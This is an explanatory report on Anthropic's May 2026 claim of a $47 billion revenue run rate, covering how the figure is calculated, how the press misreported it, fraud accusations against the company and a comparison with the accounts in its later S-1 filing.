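# Anthropic's $47 billion revenue run rate and its overtaking of OpenAI in revenue, May 2026

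## What Anthropic announced in May 2026

Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude AI models, announced on 28 May that its "run-rate revenue crossed $47 billion earlier this month". Run-rate revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year, so the figure represents a pace of about $3.9 billion a month rather than actual revenue over any twelve months. Journalists later reported that Anthropic had overtaken its older rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

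Anthropic mentioned its $47 billion run rate in half a sentence of the announcement that it had raised $65 billion from investors in its Series H (startups label successive funding rounds with letters). The round put its "post-money" valuation, which includes the money raised, at $965 billion. Amazon and other large cloud companies had already promised about $15 billion of the $65 billion. When Anthropic (2026) announced its Series G on 12 February, it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and it put its run rate at $14 billion. In three and a half months, the valuation rose to about two and a half times its February level and the run rate more than tripled.

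Anthropic said its run rate had "crossed" $47 billion, so the rate on 28 May may have been higher, and "earlier this month" could mean any day in the first four weeks of May. The company did not explain how it calculated the figure, break it down by product or customer, or give its actual revenue for any completed month. Outsiders could not check the figure against published accounts, because Anthropic was still a private company and had published none.

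That changed on 26 October, when Anthropic made public its S-1, the registration document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Readers could check the revenue claim against filed accounts within six months, which is very rare for a startup. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at $83 each, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the company raised a record $81.3 billion.

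### The two companies and where their money comes from

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Techzine's report on the funding round. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, which for Anthropic is developing advanced AI responsibly. Its customers are mostly businesses and programmers. In a September 2025 funding announcement, Anthropic (2025) reported more than 300,000 business customers and described separate offerings for businesses, developers and individuals, including a subscription for individuals called Claude Pro.

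People debating what drove the growth often cite two Anthropic products. Claude Code is a programming agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, a developer gives it a job such as fixing a bug, and it reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and returns its changes for review. Cowork, which Anthropic launched in January 2026, uses the same technology for office work in departments such as sales, legal and finance.

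OpenAI built its business around a consumer product, ChatGPT. On 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, and that the company was bringing in $2 billion of revenue a month. Business customers supplied a little over 40% of that revenue, a share OpenAI expected to reach half by the end of the year. At Anthropic, enterprise customers accounted for roughly 80% of revenue, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. OpenAI also sells to programmers, and its coding agent, Codex, had over 2 million weekly users in March. OpenAI has begun to test advertising, while Anthropic has never sold an advertisement and gave no sign in its S-1 that it plans to, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026).

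Anthropic could earn more revenue than OpenAI with far fewer consumers because businesses that run agents all day pay by volume, which has no natural limit. By OpenAI's own numbers, only about one in eighteen ChatGPT users was a subscriber, and subscribers pay a fixed fee.

Most of that volume goes through an API, the interface through which a customer's own software calls a model. The AI company charges for each token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released on the same day as the funding news, costs $5 per million tokens that the model reads and $25 per million that it writes, according to Nolan's *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* (2026). If an agent reads 200,000 tokens of code to fix a bug and writes 20,000, the reading costs $1.00 and the writing $0.50. A company whose agents do this 10,000 times a day pays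 $15,000 a day, or nearly $5.5 million a year. If the agents start taking twice as many steps, the bill roughly doubles without a new contract.

With a subscription, a person or firm pays a set amount each month for access. Subscriptions are the smaller part of Anthropic's business. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reported from the S-1 that usage-based sales made up 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Morningstar's 80% is a different figure, the share of revenue that comes from businesses. The two categories overlap heavily but not completely, since a business can take out a subscription and a lone developer can pay by the token.

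Customers can also buy Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The customer pays the cloud company, which keeps a cut. This can be easier for large firms, many of which already run their software on one of these clouds. It also makes Anthropic's revenue harder to compare with OpenAI's. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales.

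### Run-rate revenue and recognised revenue

Recognised revenue is what a company records as sales for a completed period under accounting rules (in the United States, generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP). Run-rate revenue, which many people call annualized revenue, is an estimate of a full year's revenue based on a short recent period, assuming sales continue at the same rate.

For a business with steady sales the two come out the same. A shop that sells $1,000 of goods every month has a run rate of $12,000 and records $12,000 over the year. They separate when sales grow fast. Take a shop that opens in January and doubles its sales every month:

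| Month | Sales that month | Run rate (month × 12) | Recognised revenue since opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $1,000 | $12,000 | $1,000 |
| February | $2,000 | $24,000 | $3,000 |
| March | $4,000 | $48,000 | $7,000 |
| April | $8,000 | $96,000 | $15,000 |

At the end of April, the owner can truthfully claim a run rate of $96,000, though the shop has sold only $15,000 of goods since it opened. Both figures are correct, and the difference between them comes entirely from how fast sales grew. It doesn't show whether the owner has falsified the accounts.

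A run rate doesn't show what sales will be over the next twelve months. If the shop's sales stay at April's level, it will take $96,000. If they keep doubling, it will take far more, and if April was a fluke, far less. A software company with annual contracts has some protection against a fall in sales, because its customers have already committed to spending. Anthropic has less, because customers who pay by the token can cut their spending within hours. Franzen reported from the S-1 that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments from customers, and Rolfes, interviewed in the Morningstar piece, called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

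Augment, a financial firm that holds Anthropic shares, points out in *Anthropic's S-1* that run rate is not a GAAP measure and that companies define it differently, usually from recent revenue but sometimes from recent bookings (orders customers have placed). Three days after the announcement, a Reuters column described Anthropic's method, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to the column, which Willison (2026) quoted, Anthropic annualizes the last 28 days of usage-based sales and its monthly subscription revenue separately, then adds them.

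### What Anthropic said and what others added

A good deal of what people now remember as Anthropic's claim came from somebody else. On the cause of the growth, Anthropic wrote that adoption among its global enterprise customers had continued to grow since the Series G, "and" that the run rate had crossed $47 billion. The natural reading is that the first produced the second, and it is probably the reading the company wanted, but the sentence puts the two side by side and stops there. (In February Anthropic had been more direct and had credited its growth to its position with enterprises and developers.)

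Krishna Rao, the finance chief, named Claude Code and Cowork as examples of tools the company was working to improve, but gave no revenue for either. The most direct causal claim in the announcement came from Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, who said that Claude's latest advances had driven large-scale adoption. Gerstner was not a neutral source, because his firm had just helped lead the round.

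Reporters explained the increase in different ways. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Raises $65 Billion at Nearly $1 Trillion Valuation* attributed it to Claude Code alone. Nolan, in Fortune, mentioned the spread of Claude Code in businesses, a surge in consumer users, and the limited preview of a powerful new model, Mythos. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is based on a breakdown that Anthropic published with the $47 billion figure.

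They also disagreed about the starting point, which matters more than it may seem:

- Nolan set the $47 billion against a run rate of $10 billion at the end of 2025, which makes the growth 4.7-fold in about five months.
- A day earlier, also in Fortune, Roytburg (2026), in *What's rarer than a unicorn?*, had used "a reported $7 billion in calendar 2025". That makes it nearly sevenfold, but it compares a pace with what reads as a year's total.
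- IBTimes UK gave $30 billion "a year earlier". This cannot be right, because Anthropic itself had put the run rate at $14 billion in February 2026.

The S-1 later reported recognised revenue for 2025, which Rijo quotes as $4.585 billion. Dividing the $47 billion run rate by that figure gives growth of about ten times, but this repeats the mistake of comparing a run rate with a year's total. Of these comparisons, only Nolan's uses two figures of the same kind.

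The press also added the comparison with OpenAI, which Anthropic's announcement did not mention. At first the press mainly compared valuations. Semafor reported that Anthropic had passed OpenAI as the world's most valuable AI startup, and Fortune's reporters wrote much the same. Semafor put OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion, while Nolan put it at $852 billion. The $122 billion difference matches the amount OpenAI raised in March at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, so Semafor seems to have used the valuation before the new money. Anthropic's valuation is higher on either basis, at $965 billion against $852 billion with each company's new money and $900 billion against $730 billion without it.

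A valuation is the price investors agree to pay, however, and it can be far ahead of sales or behind them. The claim that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue has a separate history. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI companies' finances, compared the two companies' growth rates (about tenfold a year for Anthropic, about 3.4-fold for OpenAI) and projected a possible crossover in mid-2026. By August reporters were treating the crossover as done. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) put Anthropic ahead on the latest reported run rates. The same comparison was possible in May, since OpenAI's $2 billion a month comes to $24 billion a year, well below Anthropic's $47 billion. But the OpenAI figure was two months old by then, and the two companies count their sales differently.

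Semafor also described Anthropic's new coding and finance tools as "a blow to software stocks". The reasoning is that businesses may stop paying for other companies' software if their staff can have an agent do a job or build a program that does it. Anthropic did not make this claim on 28 May. Share prices did fall, but they fall for many reasons, and a drop in a company's shares does not mean its sales have dropped.

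Half a sentence in a funding announcement has since been used to support four claims, and each needs its own evidence. Was the $47 billion figure correct, both by Anthropic's own method and against the accounts it later filed? Was Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in May, and on which measure? Did the growth come from Claude Code, a few very large customers, or businesses in general using more tokens? Did any of it hurt software companies' business, or only their share prices?

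## How the run rate is calculated and how it grew

Anthropic calculates its run rate in two parts. For customers who pay by the amount of model use, it takes the fees of the last 28 days and multiplies them by 13. For subscriptions, it takes one month's fees and multiplies them by 12. Then it adds the two:

run rate = 13 × (consumption fees of the last 28 days) + 12 × (subscription fees of one month)

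When the $47 billion figure came out, outsiders had to guess how it was calculated. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, first assumed that run rate meant the latest month's revenue times twelve. Two days later he quoted the Reuters column, which had the formula from an unnamed source, and Anthropic confirmed the formula in November. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports the same two multiplications from the second amendment to the S-1, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) describes the amendment similarly. Since the formula that leaked in May matches the one Anthropic later filed, the company very probably used it for the $47 billion figure. It is less certain that the company also used it for the figures from 2024 and 2025.

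Neither report of the amendment gives a reason for choosing 28 days. One possible reason is that every 28-day window has the same number of weekend days, when most offices do less work, while the number in a calendar month varies. Months also differ in length. A customer who spends $1,000 every day spends $28,000 in February and $31,000 in March, so multiplying each month's revenue by 12 would make that customer's spending seem to grow by 11%. Thirteen 28-day windows make 364 days, nearly a full year.

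Here is how the formula could produce $47 billion. The inputs are invented, because Anthropic has not published the real ones for May:

| Part | Fees in the period | Multiplier | Annualized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption, last 28 days | $3.0 billion | 13 | $39 billion |
| Subscriptions, one month | $667 million | 12 | $8 billion |
| Run rate | | | $47 billion |

In this example, customers have paid about $3.7 billion, and the other $43 billion or so is extrapolated. In the invented split, consumption is 83% of the total, slightly above the 79% that Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026) took from the filings for the first nine months of the year.

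If consumption then rises by 10% over the next 28 days, to $3.3 billion, and subscriptions stay flat, the extra $300 million of sales raises the run rate by $3.9 billion, to $50.9 billion.

The formula can also understate the current pace of sales. It uses a 28-day total, which reflects average sales over the past four weeks, so it lags when sales are climbing. If consumption grows by 40% a month, sales on the last day of the window are about 17% higher than the window's average. The run rates Anthropic announced during the spring 2026 surge were therefore probably lower than its annualized sales on the day of each announcement.

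### From $1 billion to $81 billion

Anthropic published several of its run-rate figures itself, usually alongside other news. On 6 April, when it announced a deal for computing capacity with Google and the chipmaker Broadcom, it said its run rate was more than $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a $30 billion revenue run rate* gives earlier figures, from $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion that December. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) gives the early March figure. Bloomberg reported the figure for the end of July, and Axios repeated it.

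The autumn figures come from the November amendment. Ehsan quotes a run rate of $81 billion for 31 October. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), a news flash from a Chinese technology site, that was $10 billion more than on 30 September, which puts the September figure at about $71 billion.

The gaps between these dates range from under three weeks to a year, so the table shows each rise as a growth rate per 30 days.

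| Date | Run rate | Growth per 30 days since the row above | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $1 billion | | VentureBeat |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | 20% | Anthropic |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | 36% | Anthropic, quoted by Willison |
| Early March 2026 | $19 billion | about 60% | Axios |
| 6 April 2026 | over $30 billion | about 50% | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | 30% to 70%, depending on the day in May | Anthropic |
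| End of July 2026 | $65 billion (reported) | 11% to 16% | Bloomberg, via Axios |
| 30 September 2026 | about $71 billion | 4% | TMTPost |
| 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion | 14% | Ehsan |

Growth was fastest sometime between mid-February and May. The run rate more than doubled in the 53 days from 12 February to 6 April, then rose by more than 50% in at most another 52 days. From the end of 2025 to the announcement, it grew about 5.2-fold, based on Anthropic's own starting figure of $9 billion. The $10 billion that Fortune used in May would make the increase 4.7-fold.

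The May announcement came near the end of the fastest period of growth. Anthropic seems to have expected a sharp slowdown after it. The company had told investors that the run rate would pass $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026), and it had already reached $47 billion in May. The $65 billion that Bloomberg reported for July is 30% above that target.

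Growth was much slower in August and September, at about 4% a month. This rate depends on the July figure of $65 billion, which comes from the press and not from the filing, but the accounts make it plausible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. That is an annual pace of about $68 billion, which falls between the July and September figures.

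Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed most of the lull to customers' dislike of several versions of Claude Opus and to OpenAI's impressive rival model, Astra. Mowshowitz also passed on claims that consumption revenue suffers in the third quarter for seasonal reasons, presumably because people take summer holidays. Price cuts also lowered revenue, by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third, according to an Anthropic estimate reported by Sacra. The run rate grew by 14% in October, which fits Mowshowitz's guess that growth would pick up again in the fourth quarter. We can't tell from this growth whether the products or the season caused the lull, because dissatisfied customers coming back and people returning from holiday would have the same effect on the total.

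October's increase of $10 billion was larger than Anthropic's run rate at the start of the year, though percentage growth had been several times faster in March. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, wrote in April that he had looked for any company in any era that had grown this fast at this size without acquisitions, and had found none. Zoom roughly quadrupled its revenue during the pandemic, from a far smaller base. Google went from about $400 million to $6 billion between 2002 and 2005. VandeHei compared Anthropic's run rate with what appear to be Google's full-year sales, which favors Anthropic. His conclusion still holds on a fairer comparison, because Anthropic recorded $33.2 billion of actual revenue in the first nine months of 2026, about seven times its revenue for all of 2025.

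### Claims of $100 billion

In April, Muppidi extrapolated from Anthropic's recent growth in *How Anthropic Could Hit $100 Billion in Annualized Revenue This Year*. The run rate had risen from $19 billion to $30 billion in about a month, and at that pace it would pass $100 billion within about three more months. Growth fell short of that pace, and the run rate was a reported $65 billion at the end of July.

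By September, some press reports wrongly put Anthropic's run rate above $100 billion. Anthropic's own figures put it at about $71 billion on 30 September and $81 billion a month later, and there is no sign that it had fallen from a higher level. The mistake may come from misreading a combined total, such as the $100 billion a year that Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* gives for Anthropic and OpenAI together. Anthropic may still reach $100 billion by itself before long. If its run rate grew 14% in both November and December, as it did in October, it would end the year at about $105 billion.

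### Amodei's "80-fold" remark

On 6 May, three weeks before the $47 billion announcement, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained at the company's Code with Claude developer conference why it had run short of computing power. Anthropic had planned for growth of up to tenfold a year, but in the first quarter it saw "if you were to annualize it, 80x growth per year in revenue and usage", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth* (2026). The 80x figure spread even faster than the $47 billion one.

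The important words are "if you were to annualize it". To annualize a level of sales, you multiply it. To annualize a growth *rate*, you compound it, which means asking how large the company would become if it grew by the same factor in each of the four quarters of a year. If revenue triples in one quarter, then four such quarters in a row give

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

Revenue that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year, so "80x" annualized growth means that revenue about tripled in one quarter. The company's run-rate figures also fit a tripling. Three times December's $9 billion is $27 billion, and the run rate would have passed that level around the end of March, since it was $19 billion in early March and above $30 billion on 6 April.

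VentureBeat reported the remark correctly, as growth on an annualized basis. Others did worse:

- Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, has the right explanation in the text, but the headline drops it. An 80-fold rise in one quarter would have taken the run rate from $9 billion to $720 billion.
- Digital Today, a Korean news site, wrote that first-quarter revenue and usage had grown 80-fold "from a year earlier". Revenue had in fact grown about thirteenfold. The 2025 figures that Sacra, Ehsan and Morningstar give imply that Anthropic took in roughly $376 million in the first quarter of 2025, against $4.73 billion a year later.
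- Daily Tribune's *Anthropic chases more computing muscle* (2026), following the New York Times, described a pace that could make the company 80 times bigger this year. As arithmetic this is defensible, but it reads like a forecast, and Amodei was hoping for the opposite. The same article quotes Amodei calling such growth "just crazy" and wishing for "some more normal numbers".

By 31 October the run rate was nine times its level at the end of 2025, close to the tenfold growth Anthropic had originally planned for.

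### How the method can mislead

Anthropic multiplies consumption revenue from a 28-day window by 13, so one unusually large bill can inflate the run rate. Willison pointed to an extreme case reported by Axios, in which an AI consultant said a client had spent half a billion dollars in a single month because it had forgotten to limit its employees' use of Claude. If that month fell inside the window and the client paid by consumption, the bill alone would have added $6.5 billion to the run rate, about 14% of the $47 billion. The story rests on one anonymous source, and the spending may not have occurred in May. A run rate is least suitable for this kind of sale, because a company that gets such a bill will probably set a limit and not spend as much again.

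Holidays have the opposite effect. Ehsan reports that the filing lists holiday usage among the things that can make the run rate swing. In the invented example above, suppose that no customer leaves but consumption halves for one of the four weeks. The 28-day consumption total falls by an eighth, from $3.0 billion to $2.625 billion, and the run rate drops from $47 billion to about $42 billion.

If Anthropic used the same formula for its $9 billion run rate as of 31 December, the window included Christmas, and the company's normal pace at the time may have been higher. If it was $10 billion, for example, growth to $27 billion by the end of March would be 2.7-fold instead of threefold. Compounded over four quarters, that would be 53-fold instead of 81-fold. An unusual few weeks can therefore distort an annualized growth rate much more than the run rate itself.

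Some of the revenue also came from customers Anthropic may not keep. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic flagged these customers for breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, and that the company warns tighter enforcement could affect its growth. Sacra dates the estimate to the first nine months of 2026. If the same share applied in May, such customers accounted for $2.4 billion to $3.3 billion of the $47 billion. Those past sales were real, but the formula projects a full year of fees from accounts that Anthropic might close within days of catching them.

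Until it filed its S-1, Anthropic could also choose when to announce its run rate and could stay silent in a bad month. It gave the February and May figures with funding rounds and the April figure with a major computing deal, all occasions when a company wants to look strong. The timing doesn't make the figures false, but they may be a little above the general trend. Anthropic kept some of this freedom during the filing process. According to Ehsan, the first amendment left the run rate blank, and the second filled it in as of 31 October, after a strong month.

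According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warns in its November amendment that the run rate relies on internal data no outside party has verified, is neither GAAP revenue nor a forecast, and may differ materially from actual revenue. Ehsan adds that Anthropic expects run-rate growth to slow, possibly sharply. Companies routinely put such warnings in their filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence that anything is wrong. But the half-sentence that investors read in May included none of them.

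### Did Anthropic make the numbers up?

*The Math Behind Anthropic's Mad Revenue Growth* (Muppidi, 2026) noted that by March, Anthropic's and OpenAI's growth had drawn scrutiny of how they calculated their annualized figures. Some critics went further and doubted that the revenue existed. The most outspoken was Ed Zitron, a writer who has argued for years that the AI industry is a bubble. According to Willison, Zitron was extremely sceptical of the $30 billion figure in April.

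Willison replied that Anthropic had put these numbers in announcements of its funding rounds. Lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud, and the S-1 would reveal the real numbers. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, made the same argument in a newsletter at about the same time. It is a good argument against outright invention, but a much weaker one against a flattering formula, a well-chosen date, or counting sales before the cloud partners take their cut, none of which is fraud.

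The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) made a different criticism of Zitron, about how Zitron's argument had changed. In 2024 and 2025, Zitron mostly argued that businesses were not using AI and got little from it. In 2026, Zitron shifted the emphasis to alleging fraud on the scale of Enron. The magazine read this change as an admission that the economic case had failed. That may be a fair reason to trust Zitron less, but it doesn't show that Zitron's arithmetic is wrong.

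In Where's Your Ed At's *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* (2026), published a week before the $47 billion announcement, Zitron converted the run rates back into monthly revenue: $1.17 billion for January, $1.58 billion for February and, by implication, $2.5 billion for March. The total of $5.25 billion was higher than the first-quarter revenue that the Wall Street Journal had reported, and 11% higher than the $4.73 billion later shown in the accounts. It was too high because Zitron credited each month with a pace that Anthropic reached only after the month was over, which makes a large difference when sales grow by 40% or 50% a month. The January figure is one twelfth of $14 billion, the run rate that Anthropic announced on 12 February, and the March figure is one twelfth of the run rate of 6 April. Zitron allowed that the true total might be about $4.8 billion, which was very close to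 the figure in the accounts.

Zitron's more serious evidence was a court statement of 9 March in which Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, put the company's total revenue to date at "exceeding $5 billion". Flyingpenguin's *Where's Ed* (2026) sets out the argument that this was all the money Anthropic had ever made, at a time when it was advertising a run rate of $19 billion. Zitron concluded that if the leaked first-quarter revenue was right, Anthropic must have earned over 90% of its lifetime revenue in that quarter, and that the run rates of earlier years were imaginary.

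This only follows if "exceeding $5 billion" meant "about $5 billion by 9 March", which the accounts rule out. Anthropic recorded $4.585 billion of revenue in 2025. Its 2024 sales must have been below $1 billion, since its run rate only reached that level in December. The two years together come to roughly $5 billion, so Rao was probably using the total up to the end of 2025, the last year the company had closed. By 9 March the true total was probably above $7 billion. That does exceed $5 billion, but Rao's wording was unhelpful, and Zitron was right to notice that it seemed inconsistent with the run rate.

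The 2025 revenue also fits the run rates that Zitron called imaginary. A run rate that rises from $1 billion to $9 billion over a year produces $5 billion of sales if it rises by the same dollar amount every month, and about $3.6 billion if it rises by the same percentage. The $4.585 billion in the accounts lies between the two. The first quarter of 2026 accounted for about half of all the revenue Anthropic had earned by the end of that quarter, not over 90%.

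## What the accounts filed with the US regulator show

The accounts that disproved Zitron's argument are in Anthropic's S-1, which also describes the business, its risks and who will control it. In *AI*, a newsletter post, Parekh (2026) counts 335 pages in the filing, 94 of them about risks.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not vouch for what companies file, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The figures still deserve more trust than those in a press release, because investors can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sell the shares over a serious error. US rules also require an independent auditor to check the full-year accounts, in this case those for 2023 to 2025. The 2026 accounts, which cover May, are unaudited,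 as Rijo noted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

Anthropic filed in stages:

- On 1 June 2026 it said it had sent the SEC a confidential draft, which only the regulator's staff could read.
- On 26 October it filed publicly, with results up to 30 June.
- On 2 November it filed a first amendment, which added the third quarter.
- On 10 November it filed a second amendment, which added the run rate as of 31 October.

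The October version left much blank, including the price range and the total that Anthropic had promised to spend on computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). It also had no third-quarter results, and some people accused Anthropic of hiding a weak quarter. Mowshowitz thought the accusation was unfair because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier and Anthropic had already shown investors its third-quarter revenue. The results appeared a week later.

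The shares now trade on the Nasdaq under the symbol ANT. In the second amendment Anthropic still expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, as Ehsan reported, but demand was strong enough for it to sell about 980 million at $83. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, according to CBS News, and closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By 24 November they had dropped to $81.91, below the offer price (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*), but they recovered to $91.88 on 4 December (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*). These prices don't show whether the May figure was right, but as a listed company Anthropic now has to publish results regularly, and its first annual report should contain audited figures for 2026.

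### Revenue by year and quarter

The figures below are those that Rijo, Parekh, Nolan and Ehsan quote from the filings. Anthropic recorded revenue of $4.585 billion in 2025, up from $386 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2023, when it began selling commercially. The quarters were as follows:

| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Growth on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.376 billion | |
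| Q2 2025 | $0.787 billion | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | $1.382 billion | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.040 billion (by subtraction) | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.731 billion | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.555 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.956 billion | 47% |

Two figures for 2025 that circulated when Anthropic announced its $47 billion run rate were higher than the total in the accounts. Roytburg gave $7 billion for "calendar 2025", about 50% too high. AlgeriaTech (2026), citing CNBC, gave $10 billion for "all of 2025", more than twice the actual total.

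The $10 billion figure probably began as a run rate. Fortune (2026) used the same number for Anthropic's annual pace at the end of 2025, which could easily be mistaken for a year's sales. The figure could also be revenue from the wrong year. Quartz (2026) cited a CNBC report that Anthropic's 2026 revenue had already reached $10 billion by about 21 May, which is plausible, since the company had taken in $4.7 billion by the end of March and was selling more than $3 billion a month. The $7 billion figure may also be a run rate, from the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic's pace was around that level.

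Both mistakes made Anthropic look larger in 2025, and so made its growth in 2026 look slower than it was.

### Testing the $47 billion

The quickest test of the $47 billion run rate is to multiply second-quarter revenue by four, which gives $46.2 billion, within 2% of that figure. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* did the same calculation in August with preliminary figures and got about $46 billion.

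If sales averaged an annual pace of $46 billion across the quarter, they must have reached at least that pace at some point in it. The accounts therefore make it hard to argue that Anthropic never sold at the $47 billion rate it announced. The timing is easier to question. In a quarter of fast growth, the pace should be below the average in April and above it in June, and Anthropic said it had passed $47 billion in May, possibly early in May.

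A better test is to predict the quarter's revenue from the run rates reported at different dates and compare the prediction with the accounts. The relevant run rates are $30 billion on 6 April, $47 billion in May and $65 billion at the end of July. Anthropic gave the first two. The third comes from an unnamed person cited in a Reuters story that Cyprus Mail (2026) carried.

Each run rate is based mostly on sales in the previous 28 days, so it describes the pace of sales about two weeks earlier. The figure for 6 April describes the pace around 23 March, and the one for 31 July describes the pace around 17 July. Anthropic did not say on which day in May its run rate passed $47 billion. If the 28 days ended on 14 May, their midpoint was 30 April.

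The calculation then needs three more assumptions:

- The pace grew by a constant percentage per day between one point and the next.
- Each figure was exact, though Anthropic said "surpassed" and "crossed".
- Subscriptions, which Anthropic annualizes from a month and not from 28 days, behaved like the rest.

From 23 March to 30 April, growth from $30 billion to $47 billion works out at about 1.2% a day. From then to 17 July, growth to $65 billion is only about 0.4% a day. To turn an annual pace into sales, multiply the average pace by the number of days and divide by 365:

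| Period | Pace at start | Pace at end | Average pace | Days | Predicted sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | $33.0 billion | $47.0 billion | $39.6 billion | 30 | $3.25 billion |
| May and June | $47.0 billion | $60.6 billion | $53.5 billion | 61 | $8.94 billion |
| Second quarter | | | | 91 | $12.19 billion |

The prediction is 5.5% above the $11.555 billion that Anthropic recorded. That is close for an estimate based on three round numbers, but the gap could mean that the run rates were inflated.

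If the run-rate formula routinely counted sales that never reached the accounts, the same method should also overshoot in the other quarters, but it does so by less than 1%. For the first quarter, using the run rates from December to May and taking "early March" to mean 3 March, it predicts $4.75 billion, against $4.731 billion in the accounts. (Moving that date by a few days changes the result by up to 2%.) For the third quarter, using the run rates from May to October, it predicts $17.1 billion, against $16.956 billion in the accounts.

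The trouble is therefore probably specific to the second quarter, and the missing date in May is the obvious suspect:

| Last day of the May window | Predicted second-quarter revenue | Compared with the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | $12.8 billion | 11% above |
| 14 May | $12.2 billion | 5.5% above |
| 27 May | $11.6 billion | less than 1% above |

If Anthropic passed $47 billion in the second half of May, most of the gap disappears. The phrase "earlier this month", in an announcement dated 28 May, could just about mean that.

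The gap could also have arisen because growth was uneven, with a weak June and a strong July, so that a smooth line between May and July overstates June's sales. Or the May window may have contained an unusually large bill. A consultant told Axios about a half-billion-dollar bill, which would be about the right size. If it fell in that window, the underlying pace was about $40.5 billion, and the prediction for the quarter, counting the bill once, is roughly $11.7 billion. But there is no evidence that the bill fell in that window, and a late date in May explains the gap without it. Refunds and credits could also have reduced recorded revenue after Anthropic calculated its run rate.

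However, Anthropic said only that its run rate had passed $30 billion and $47 billion. The true figures may have been slightly higher, which would raise the prediction and widen the gap.

Centring each run rate in its window changes the result a good deal. Treating each one instead as the pace on the window's last day, and still assuming 14 May, gives about $11.1 billion, 4% below the accounts. That could lead a reader to conclude that Anthropic had understated its run rates.

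The accounts therefore support $47 billion as a fair estimate of Anthropic's revenue run rate in the spring, using Anthropic's own method of counting revenue. They can't show that the run rate was exactly $47 billion in any particular four weeks, because Anthropic has published revenue by quarter but not by month.

### The forecast from May

About a week before the announcement, the press reported that Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million for the quarter. The figures came from investor materials that The Wall Street Journal obtained and Bloomberg independently verified, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $900B Valuation Bid Makes More Sense Now* (2026).

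Actual revenue was 6% higher than the forecast, which had already looked low compared with the $47 billion run rate. On the estimate above, Anthropic sold about $3.25 billion in April. If the run rate had then stayed at $47 billion, May and June would have brought in another $7.85 billion, for a total of $11.1 billion. Anthropic either was being cautious with investors or had prepared the forecast before the latest surge.

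Anthropic's profit was about four times the forecast when measured on the same basis. The forecast left out share-based pay, as does Anthropic's "adjusted" profit. That adjusted profit was 19% of second-quarter revenue, as Nolan reported, or about $2.2 billion. The $974 million operating profit in the accounts counts share-based pay as a cost, so comparing it with the forecast makes the error look much smaller.

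Leaked figures for completed quarters were more accurate. The press reported $4.8 billion for the first quarter, and the accounts show $4.731 billion. For the second quarter, Axios reported Bloomberg's preliminary figure of more than $11.5 billion, and the final figure was $11.555 billion. Anthropic told investors that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, then reported $16.956 billion in its filing. This is some reason to trust the July run rate, which the press also got from information Anthropic gave investors.

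### What it cost to earn the revenue

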